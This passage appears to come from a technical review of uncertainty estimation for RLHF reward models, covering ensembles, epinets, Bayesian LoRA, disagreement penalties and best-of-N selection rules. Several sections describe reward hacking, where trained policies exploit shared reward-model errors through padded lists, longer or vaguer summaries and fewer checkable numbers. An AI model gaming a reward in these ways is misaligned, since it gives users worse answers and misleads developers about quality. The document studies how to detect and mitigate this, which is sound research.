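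They ranked the pairs by this error and by the ensemble's variance, then compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. At 0.36, one ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. Ensembles trained without the bootstrap did about as well.

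The same models were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. The usual measure of calibration sorts predictions into bins, takes the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions. Good calibration doesn't show that a model can identify where it has little data. In the three-model example, both reward gaps of −1, 0 and 1 and reward gaps of 0, 0 and 0 lead to a prediction of 50%. If people chose each response half the time, both predictions would count as perfectly calibrated.

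Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The members started with the same weights except in the last layer, and fine-tuning on a small dataset changes those weights little. Staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few comparisons, but it also leads the members to generalise similarly and make similar mistakes. Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several separate language models but did not test whether this would help.

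The failure may not generalize beyond this experiment. Even when trained on every label, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 62% of test comparisons, so no method of choosing labels could have beaten random choice by much. The program could also choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and it might have learned more from pairs written for the purpose.

The correlation of 0.36 with error shows that disagreement was a weak guide to individual mistakes, but it does not show how much better an ideal estimate would have done. This is because an uncertainty estimate predicts the typical size of an error, and a single error can be much smaller or larger. If every pair were equally uncertain, even a perfect estimate would have no correlation with the actual errors.

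### Mistakes that every member makes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can miss when its members make similar mistakes. Suppose J reward models score responses on a common scale, each with errors of variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

v × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

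while their expected disagreement, the average squared distance from the average score, is

v × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

With 42 models and a correlation of 0.9, the error of the average has variance 0.90v, but the disagreement is only 0.10v. Using the disagreement as the error variance would underestimate it by a factor of nine. Averaging the 42 models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

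Gleave and Irving guessed from the rising correlation that ensembles of thousands of models might give adequate estimates. Adding models makes the measure of disagreement more precise, but it does not reveal errors that all the models share, such as those they would learn from human labelers who favor flattery. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never reveal a shared error. If every model overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be for a response that was better by that amount and scored correctly. To find such an error, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers.

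### Cheaper estimates

A full ensemble multiplies the cost of training and storage by the number of members. Its reward estimate is the average of the members' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

uncertainty = √(sum of (member's score − average score)² / (K − 1))

where K is the number of members. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model took up about 90 gigabytes. The team's cheaper version trains one network partway and then attaches nine more output heads, so that ten heads share the rest of the network.

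Heads that learn from the same features and the same data can end up almost identical. One way to keep them apart is to add a fixed random network, called a prior network, to each head:

member's score = trained part + fixed random part

Suppose the comparisons show that one response beats another by 1 point. One ensemble member's random network gives a gap of 0.5, and another's gives −0.5. Training teaches their trained parts gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, so both totals equal 1. On pairs unlike any in the data, training has not taught the trained parts to offset the random networks, so the members still disagree. The random networks need no training, but the program still has to run them. Dwaracherla and colleagues keep heads apart in a similar way, by penalizing each head for moving away from its random starting weights.

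An epistemic neural network replaces the separate members of an ensemble with one network that takes an extra random input, z, called the epistemic index. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes the general method. Each value of z gives one plausible reward function. The program draws z from a fixed distribution and keeps it the same while scoring a set of responses. It then scores them again with other values of z, and the spread in each response's scores measures epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z selects a member.

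A cheaper form adds a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary one:

score = base network(x, y) + trained epinet(features, z) + fixed prior network(x, y, z)

The features are usually the base network's last-layer outputs, and training the epinet does not change them. On small artificial problems, an epinet with two hidden layers of 15 units matched large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an epinet with a nine-billion-parameter model, where it accounts for a tiny fraction of the total parameters.

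A developer can also calculate uncertainty without training several versions of anything. If the reward is a weighted sum of the network's last-layer features, the problem resembles linear regression. For each comparison, let d be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and let

H = λI + sum of d dᵀ over all comparisons

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 reflects how small the weights were expected to be before any data arrived. The uncertainty in the reward gap of a new pair with difference d is then √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), which people call a confidence width.

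For example, suppose there are two features, length and politeness, and 99 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in length and not at all in politeness. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 100 for length and 1 for politeness. The width is 0.1 for a new pair that differs by 1 only in length, and 1 for a pair that differs by 1 only in politeness. For a network with 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the number of parameters in another language model.

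A common Bayesian method, the Laplace approximation, also weights each comparison by p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights so that a program can update H after each comparison without recomputing the whole sum. The width then depends on which pairs people compared, but not on which response they preferred. It also misses any difference between responses that the network's features do not represent.

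Bayesian methods can cover more of the network through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction, so the matrix becomes W + BA, where B and A are narrow. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 17 million. The Laplace approximation then estimates uncertainty in three steps:

1. Find the correction that best fits the comparisons.
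2. Measure how sharply the loss curves around it. The data determines the weights well in directions where the loss rises steeply, and poorly where it is flat.
3. Treat the weights as normally distributed, with the inverse of the curvature matrix H as their covariance. The uncertainty in a score is √(gᵀ H⁻¹ g), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights.

The full curvature matrix for this one correction would have 4.3 billion entries, so *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) approximates it with a Kronecker factorisation, which uses much smaller matrices. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead learns a distribution over corrections during training. It uses 0.3% more peak memory than ordinary LoRA, whereas an ensemble uses about three times as much as ordinary LoRA. However, each uncertainty estimate requires running the model with several sampled corrections.

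Monte Carlo dropout also needs no second model. It runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty. *Evidential Transformation Network* runs the network 20 times per estimate. All of these less resource-intensive methods still depend on a single pretrained model, so none of them removes the cause that Gleave and Irving suspected.

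### Predicting several labels at once

Predicting several labels jointly can distinguish a model's ignorance from a known split in the labels, even when predicting one label at a time can't. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* explains this with a slot machine. All but one of its arms pay out half the time, and the remaining arm pays out either always or never, with equal probability. A single pull of any arm therefore has a 50% chance of paying out. But two pulls of the unknown arm must give the same result, while two pulls of any other arm match half the time.

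The best strategy is to pull the unknown arm once and keep pulling it if it gives a reward. A learner that uses only single-pull predictions cannot identify that arm, and the learner's expected loss grows with the number of arms.

Preference labels work in the same way. An epistemic neural network gives a set of labels the probability

P(label 1, label 2, …) = average over z of P(label 1 | z) × P(label 2 | z) × …

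Suppose ten independent raters compare the two responses in the three-model example. If all three models give a gap of 0, the probability that every rater chooses the same response is 0.2%. If the gaps are −1, 0 and 1, the probability is 3%, because unanimous labels are much more likely if the true gap is −1 or 1 than if it is 0. The joint loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the whole set of labels.

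In tests on data from small random neural networks, most estimators were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary network when predicting one label, but they differed clearly when predicting ten labels jointly. Estimators with better joint predictions also tended to lead to better decisions.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found a similar difference with language reward models. They trained an ensemble of ten small heads on the last-layer output of Gemini Nano, a small Google model, using 40,000 simulated comparisons. The ensemble's loss on single labels was close to that of an ordinary reward model, but its joint loss was much lower.

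These heads shared every layer of the pretrained model, more than Gleave and Irving's ensembles did, so sharing may not fully explain the earlier failure. The later experiment also had about ten times as many labels and a penalty that kept the heads different from each other. But its test was easier, because an ordinary reward model treats the labels as independent once it has made its prediction. An ensemble can therefore beat it on joint loss without predicting individual errors well.

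### Recent comparisons of estimators

*RewardUQ* compares four estimators: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout in a DPO model, and confidence widths on the last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the LoRA ensembles and dropout took too much compute to test above 4 billion.

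Each estimator gives an interval around a score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Confidence widths did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one dataset.

The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already gone through reward training on about 26 million comparisons. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models. The benefit of a specialised starting model may come partly from more accurate predictions, which also raise the score, so this result may not conflict with Gleave and Irving's concern about staying close to a shared model. Suppose a model is confident in 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its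 wrong ones. Raising its accuracy from 60% to 90% raises its score from 0.20 to 0.32, even though its confidence is no better at separating right from wrong.

All four methods were reasonably well calibrated on the two models the team examined most closely. The team did not test whether the estimates improved later training or the choice of questions.

Other recent results on choosing questions are mostly discouraging. *probly* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on tabular data, and most failed to beat random choice. Selecting by total uncertainty consistently beat selecting by epistemic uncertainty alone, possibly because labels are noisiest near the boundary between classes, where new examples are useful. The usual argument for epistemic uncertainty implies the opposite, but the tests did not involve language or preferences.

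*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to avoid harmful answers with one judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, though the change varied widely between runs. Active selection left the accuracy unchanged.

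The method picked the prompts where the policy's responses varied most, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty, and a large gap often means the model is already confident about which response is better. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this selection rule than against ensembles.

Uncertainty estimates can also fail on unfamiliar material. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports tests of several LoRA-based methods on multiple-choice questions. One method, C-LoRA, had a calibration error of 6.5 percentage points on questions from the same source as its training data. On chemistry and physics questions, the error rose to 26 and 30 points, while accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%. Reward models face a similar shift when reinforcement learning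 moves a policy towards responses unlike the ones people compared.

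## Penalising disagreement between reward models

An uncertainty estimate that is too weak to help choose which questions to ask could still make training safer. It mainly needs to be large for responses with badly inflated scores, because training pushes the language model towards those responses. The simplest approach is to train several reward models and lower a response's score where they disagree. Most later work builds on two experiments from late 2023, which tested this on language models and reached different conclusions.

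### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average score − λ × (average squared distance of the scores from that average), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

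Suppose five reward models score four responses to the same question, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic answer | 5.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Padded list | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Excellent answer | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, −2.0 | 2.00 | −2.0 | 0.00 |

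Only the first reward model overrates the off-topic answer, but its score of 5 raises that answer's mean above the sound answer's. The worst-case rule leaves out the 5 and ranks the sound answer higher, as does the variance penalty.

The padded list is worse than the sound answer, but all five reward models have learned to give padding higher scores, and each scores the list exactly 1 point higher. All three rules therefore rank the list above the sound answer, whatever the value of λ, because adding 1 point to every score raises the mean and the minimum by 1 and leaves the variance unchanged.

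The excellent answer shows the price of caution. One reward model badly underrates it, so both cautious rules put it below the sound answer.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) includes real examples of the first two problems. In one, a single reward model scores an off-topic reply highly. In the other, every reward model gives a high score to a long reply that doesn't answer the question.

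The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale. If one reward model scored every response 10 points lower than the others, the rule would always return that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by keeping each pair's scores centred on zero during training, as *RewardUQ* does.

These penalties assume that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this assumption for grid worlds and simulated robots. The padded list violates it, because the error is large but the reward models barely disagree.

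### Ensembles trained on a gold model's labels

Coste and colleagues used open models to recreate Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold reward. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model chose between them. In one version of the data, the team reversed 25% of these choices, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

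The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters.

For best-of-N, the team went up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with reversed labels. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation with either kind of label, but taking the mean did with reversed labels.

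Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the gold reward still fell late in training under the cautious rules, though less than with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold reward was clearly lower.

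The team also tracked the variance between the reward models. It grew about 2.5-fold during training when PPO maximised the mean with reversed labels, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. So a policy does drift towards responses on which the reward models disagree, unless something discourages it.

Percentage gains in gold reward are hard to interpret, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Win rates are clearer. The table shows how often the ensemble's final responses beat those from a single reward model, according to the gold model, with 25% of labels reversed:

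| Reward model size and method | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-N | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-N | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Plain averaging accounts for most of the gain under best-of-N. Under PPO, the variance penalty adds 7 to 8 points, and averaging alone barely helps with the smallest reward models. This is consistent with PPO moving the policy much further than best-of-N does from the text the reward models were trained on.

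Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-N, and also in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. But their design favoured ensembles in two ways. The same gold model labelled the data and judged the results, so responses that matched any flaws in its preferences were scored as good. They also added noise by reversing labels at random, which favours no particular kind of response and so gave the five reward models no common bias to learn, though human raters may well share one.

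### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used human labels, and they tested Gleave and Irving's proposal to pretrain the members of an ensemble separately.

The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent news summaries. For the news summaries, the reward came from a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

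The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks an average of 2.21 points higher than random summaries. Other reward models built from the same pretrained model scored those picks 1.96 points higher, while those with different pretraining scored them only 1.68 points higher. Reward models with the same pretraining therefore shared more errors.

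A plausible reason is that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a network weighs features it already has. If a pretrained model represents length and thoroughness in nearly the same way, fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of comparisons may not separate them, and every reward model built on it will tend to confuse the two. A network with different pretraining may separate them, or confuse some other pair, so its mistakes are more likely to show up as disagreement between the reward models, and averaging can partly cancel them.

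The benefit appeared in the final summaries. The next table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-64 beat the unselected policy, with ensembles of five and the mean rule:

| Size of each reward model | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

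Pretraining each reward model separately roughly doubled the gain from an ensemble, or more than doubled it. But a single reward model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, which have 3.9 billion parameters in total. Developers who can afford to pretrain five models could often spend the money on one larger model instead.

The rule for combining scores mattered less than which reward models were in the ensemble. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. For the largest ensemble with different pretraining, the worst-case rule won 88.3% of the time, against 90.0% for the mean. Cautious rules seem to help most when the individual reward models are poor.

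Ensembles reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, loosening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's reward from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for an ensemble whose members were pretrained differently.

The evaluator in these tests was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could make the same mistakes as the ensemble. The team repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles higher, but it detected more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement between the two 2023 papers, since ensembles looked best when the judge had also produced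 the preference labels and worst when it had no connection with them.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the trained policies had acquired, using 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining. They found five:

- The assistant wrote lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data contained one, whether raters had preferred or rejected the response. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
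- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

The raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both. The lists are harder to explain because the labels did not favour them on this measure.

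Penalising disagreement gave little protection because the reward models extrapolated in the same direction. Suppose five of them add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each unit of length. They disagree more about longer responses, but the worst-case reward still rises by 0.8 per unit, so training keeps lengthening the text. The variance is 0.02 times the length squared, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would stop the growth only at 50 units, well past the 3 units at which people might stop preferring longer responses.

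Eisenstein and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that disagreement within an ensemble is informative near the boundary between two classes but too small far from the training data. They suggest that Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness, since neither measures how far a response is from the training comparisons.

### When averaging evaluators helps

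Afrin and Shihab, whose paper appeared in August 2026, ask how much protection an average gives when a program searches for high scores. Let v now be the variance of the averaged error, which falls as reward models are added but stays high if their errors are correlated. Suppose the program draws N responses and returns the one with the highest average score. If the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then

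average overstatement of the winner's quality ≤ √(2v log N)

The proof bounds the largest of the N errors:

1. For any t > 0, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all N responses.
2. Each term in that sum averages at most exp(t²v/2), so the sum averages at most N × exp(t²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log N)/t + tv/2.
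4. This is smallest at t = √(2 log N / v), where it equals √(2v log N).

A similar bound applies to the quality lost by picking the wrong response. The chosen response's average score is at least as high as that of the truly best response, so the loss can't exceed the difference between the errors in their scores. On average, that difference is at most twice the bound above.

Suppose N = 32 and each reward model's errors have a variance of 1. The bound on the overstatement is then 2.63 for a single reward model and 1.32 for four with independent errors. If the four models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound falls only to 2.08, and with a correlation of 0.9, only to 2.53.

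Averaging therefore lowers the bound whenever the errors are less than perfectly correlated, provided that three other conditions hold:

- The scores must be on a common scale.
- The reward models must be about equally accurate. If one has an error variance of 1, another has 4, and their correlation is 0.5, the average has a variance of 1.75, so the better model would do better alone.
- The errors must keep a mean of zero and light tails on the responses that the search actually produces.

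The last condition is reasonable for best-of-N from a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy, which may then produce responses that every reward model overrates. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover training in which the condition fails. The guarantee is therefore weakest in reinforcement learning, where Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared hacks.

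Afrin and Shihab measured how correlated the errors of four real reward models from three model families were. Together, the four reduced error variance only about as much as 1.5 independent models would, implying a correlation of about 0.55. They also tested selecting the best of 32 responses from each of two small language models. Going from one reward model to four cut the overestimate of the selected response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, in standardised units. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

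These figures depend on what counts as true quality. Afrin and Shihab used another reward model as the judge, and they prove that independent noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. That noise would make 1.5 too low. If the judge shares the ensemble's mistakes, the measurement misses them and 1.5 is too high. In a separate check, two candidate judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality.

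A second experiment avoided the problem by using mathematics problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for 44 of them. Selecting answers with the best single reward model gave a correct answer to 9 problems, and using the mean of five reward models gave 12. The worst-case rule, a penalty for disagreement, and a weighting based on the measured error correlations each gave 13. None of these rules differed significantly from the mean.

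To measure the benefit of averaging, Afrin and Shihab compared the panel of five with the average result of its members used individually. The panel's success rate was a modest 2.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of rule matters little in best-of-N, but it comes from one task and one very weak policy, which got only 3% of its answers right. With so few successes, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference between rules.

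Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error from the mathematics answers. With 80 problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require roughly 100,000 pairs of responses.

### Shared networks and merged weights

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests the shared-network design, which needs less compute, using three linear output heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network. When scored with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, ordinary PPO over-optimised, while PPO with the three-headed reward model did better over three seeds. The heads share all the network's features as well as its pretraining, so the padded-list problem should be at least as severe as in a full ensemble.

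Another approach averages the weights of several networks to form one, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. WARM averages separately fine-tuned reward models. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, instead average parts of one network. They make eight copies, called experts, of its feed-forward layers. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses some of the other seven. After training the network on comparisons, they merge the eight experts into one by a weighted average.

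Fu and Xue tested this in a 1.1-billion-parameter network, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For most of PPO training, the versions that had used four or six routed experts led to a higher gold reward than WARM or a four-model ensemble under any of Coste's three rules. The gold reward still declined after its peak, so some reward hacking remained.

Their accuracy figures are less convincing. On helpfulness comparisons, the merged model scored 57.6%, the mean of the ensemble 55.0% and a single reward model 44.6%, which is worse than guessing. The test had only 500 comparisons, so sampling error alone gives each figure a standard error of about 2.2 points.

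Merging also removes the information that a disagreement penalty needs, because a merged network gives one score, which doesn't show whether the original networks agreed. Although merging can average out the original networks' errors, the merged score can't be used to detect them.

### Conservative training before online training

Developers can also be cautious by keeping the policy close to the reference policy during offline training, hoping that it will exploit the reward model less once online training begins. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June preprint, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that conservative offline training instead narrows the policy, which then exploits the reward model faster during online training.

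They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on general preference data, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. To measure hacking, they divided the reward models' score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the second ratio from the first, and summed the positive differences over training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so hacking appeared to increase with β.

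This is weak evidence. The preprint reports one run for each value of β, and three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six, so the ordering alone cannot justify the reported significance level of below 0.05. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online stage, so any effect could come from that stage rather than from the offline training.

The measure is unreliable. The difference was negative for most of training, meaning accuracy had grown by a larger factor than the reward models' score. Negative values are not a sign of hacking, and the totals leave them out. In the run with the lowest β, the difference fell as low as −3 million, which suggests a division by almost zero, as would happen if the model got none of the first problems right.

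The mechanism Sahoo and colleagues propose is that a higher β reduces the policy's entropy, but the three policies had nearly the same entropy before online training, at 0.81 to 0.82. Their appendix derives the opposite, that entropy rises with β. Neither claim holds in general, because in the two-response example from the start of this report, the best policy is almost evenly split at β = 0.5 but lopsided at both 0.1 and 1.

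Sahoo and colleagues also recommend keeping β below about 1.08, a threshold they derived by fitting a three-parameter curve to three points. They concede that such a curve fits exactly by construction, and that the claim needs testing with more values of β and other models. The experiment also provides no evidence about disagreement penalties, because the online stage maximised the plain mean. A fair test of the claim would vary β only in the offline stage, keep the online penalty fixed, and repeat each run several times.

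## Picking the best of many sampled answers

Penalizing disagreement requires several reward models, but a developer with only one can still use its scores cautiously. Best-of-N sampling is convenient for studying how to do this, because the language model and the reward model stay fixed and only the selection rule changes. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model, explain why best-of-N gets worse when N is large, and propose a rule that avoids this.

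### Average error and coverage

The analysis takes one prompt at a time. Each response y has a true reward r(y), which nobody observes, and a score s(y) from the reward model. Both lie between 0 and a maximum R. The results depend on two quantities:

- **Average error:** ε² is the average of (s(y) − r(y))² over responses from the reference policy π₀, which here is the fixed language model.
- **Coverage:** C is the average of π★(y)/π₀(y) over responses from π★, a better policy that the selection rule tries to match. If π★ always gives one excellent response, and the reference policy writes that response 10% of the time, C is 10. A smaller C means better coverage.

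ε² can be small even when errors on rare responses are large. An error of 1 on a response that appears once in a thousand samples adds only 0.001 to ε².

Coverage determines how much such errors can matter. For any policy π, let C(π) be the average of π/π₀ over its own responses. Then

average size of the error under π ≤ √(C(π) × ε²)

The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The left side is the average of (π/π₀) × |s − r| over the reference policy's responses, which is at most √(average of (π/π₀)²) × ε. The average of (π/π₀)² over the same responses is C(π).

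Huang and colleagues prove that, for C of at least 16, every selection rule falls short of π★ by at least ¼√(Cε²) on some problem.

### Why more samples eventually hurt

Suppose a language model gives three answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong only about the overrated answer, so ε² is 0.001. Best-of-N returns that answer whenever it is among the samples. Otherwise, it returns the good answer if that was sampled.

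| N | Returns the good answer | Returns the overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 44 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The general result has the same shape. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of π★ by at most

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The part that shrinks with N reflects the risk of never sampling a response as good as those of π★, and the part that grows with N comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-N returns one of its N samples, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as before. Its own coverage number is therefore at most N, and the error inequality gives √(Nε²) for the part that grows.

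Ignoring logarithms and taking R = 1, the best N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then about (Cε²)^(1/3). If Cε² is 0.0001, this is 0.046, whereas √(Cε²) is 0.01. Best-of-N can't avoid this gap in the worst case, because for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which it falls short by about ε^(2/3). But that problem can depend on N, so a developer may still be able to find a good N by testing on the prompts they care about.

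Best-of-N also does nearly as well as any rule when the largest value of π★/π₀ is close to its average. This holds when answers are simply right or wrong, because we can then take π★ to be the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor.

In other problems, the ratio's maximum can be far larger than its average under π★. In one of the paper's constructions, the reference policy assigns response i probability 3/4^i, and π★ assigns it 1/2^i. If the ratio grows up to i = 20 and then levels off, its maximum is about a million, but its average under π★ is 7.7.

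### Accepting a good enough answer

Huang and colleagues' alternative aims for the policy that maximises

average score − β × χ²(π ‖ π₀)

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. At the maximum, s(y) − β × π(y)/π₀(y) has the same value, λ, for every response that keeps some probability. Solving for π gives

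π(y) = π₀(y) × max{0, (s(y) − λ)/β}

Responses that score below λ get no probability at all. The rule approximates this distribution without any training:

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Choose λ so that the average of max{0, (s − λ)/β} over the samples is 1. If the k highest scores exceed λ, then λ = (their sum − Nβ)/k. The program sorts the scores and finds the k for which this is consistent.
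3. Take responses one at a time and accept each with probability max{0, s − λ}/(R − λ). Return the first one accepted. This is rejection sampling.
4. If nothing is accepted, return another random sample.

In theory, step 3 uses a new batch of samples, but in the experiments the team reused the original batch and fell back on best-of-N if no response was accepted.

In the three-answer example with R = 1 and β = 0.05, λ is about 0.31. The program always rejects the ordinary answer, accepts the good answer 71% of the time and always accepts the overrated one. But the good answer comes up 100 times as often as the overrated one, so the program returns the good answer 98.6% of the time and the overrated one 1.4%. The program needs about 14 samples on average to accept one. Increasing N further barely changes these figures, because the program stops at the first accepted answer instead of looking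 for the highest score.

For N above roughly R/β, apart from a logarithmic factor, the rule's shortfall is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

Here βC is the reward lost by staying near the reference policy, and ε²/β limits the loss from the reward model's errors. Those errors can raise a policy's average score by at most √C(π) × ε, while the penalty grows as βC(π)/2. The difference is largest when √C(π) = ε/β, where it equals ε²/(2β), so errors can't raise a policy's score after the penalty by more than that, however far the policy moves from the reference.

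With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(Cε²), so the rule matches the best possible performance up to a constant factor. It needs about 1/ε samples, somewhat more than the roughly 1/ε^(2/3) that best-of-N uses at its best N.

A rule that starts out better than the bound can still get worse as N grows, though not worse than the bound. Developers also don't know ε or C, so they have to tune β. And if the reward model has learned to score flattery highly, its scores are wrong for common responses as well as rare ones, which makes ε large and the guarantee weak.

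### χ² and KL penalties

A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of π/π₀, whereas a χ² penalty depends on the ratio itself. The difference is greatest for rare responses. This is what it costs to raise one response's probability to 50%, keeping the others in proportion:

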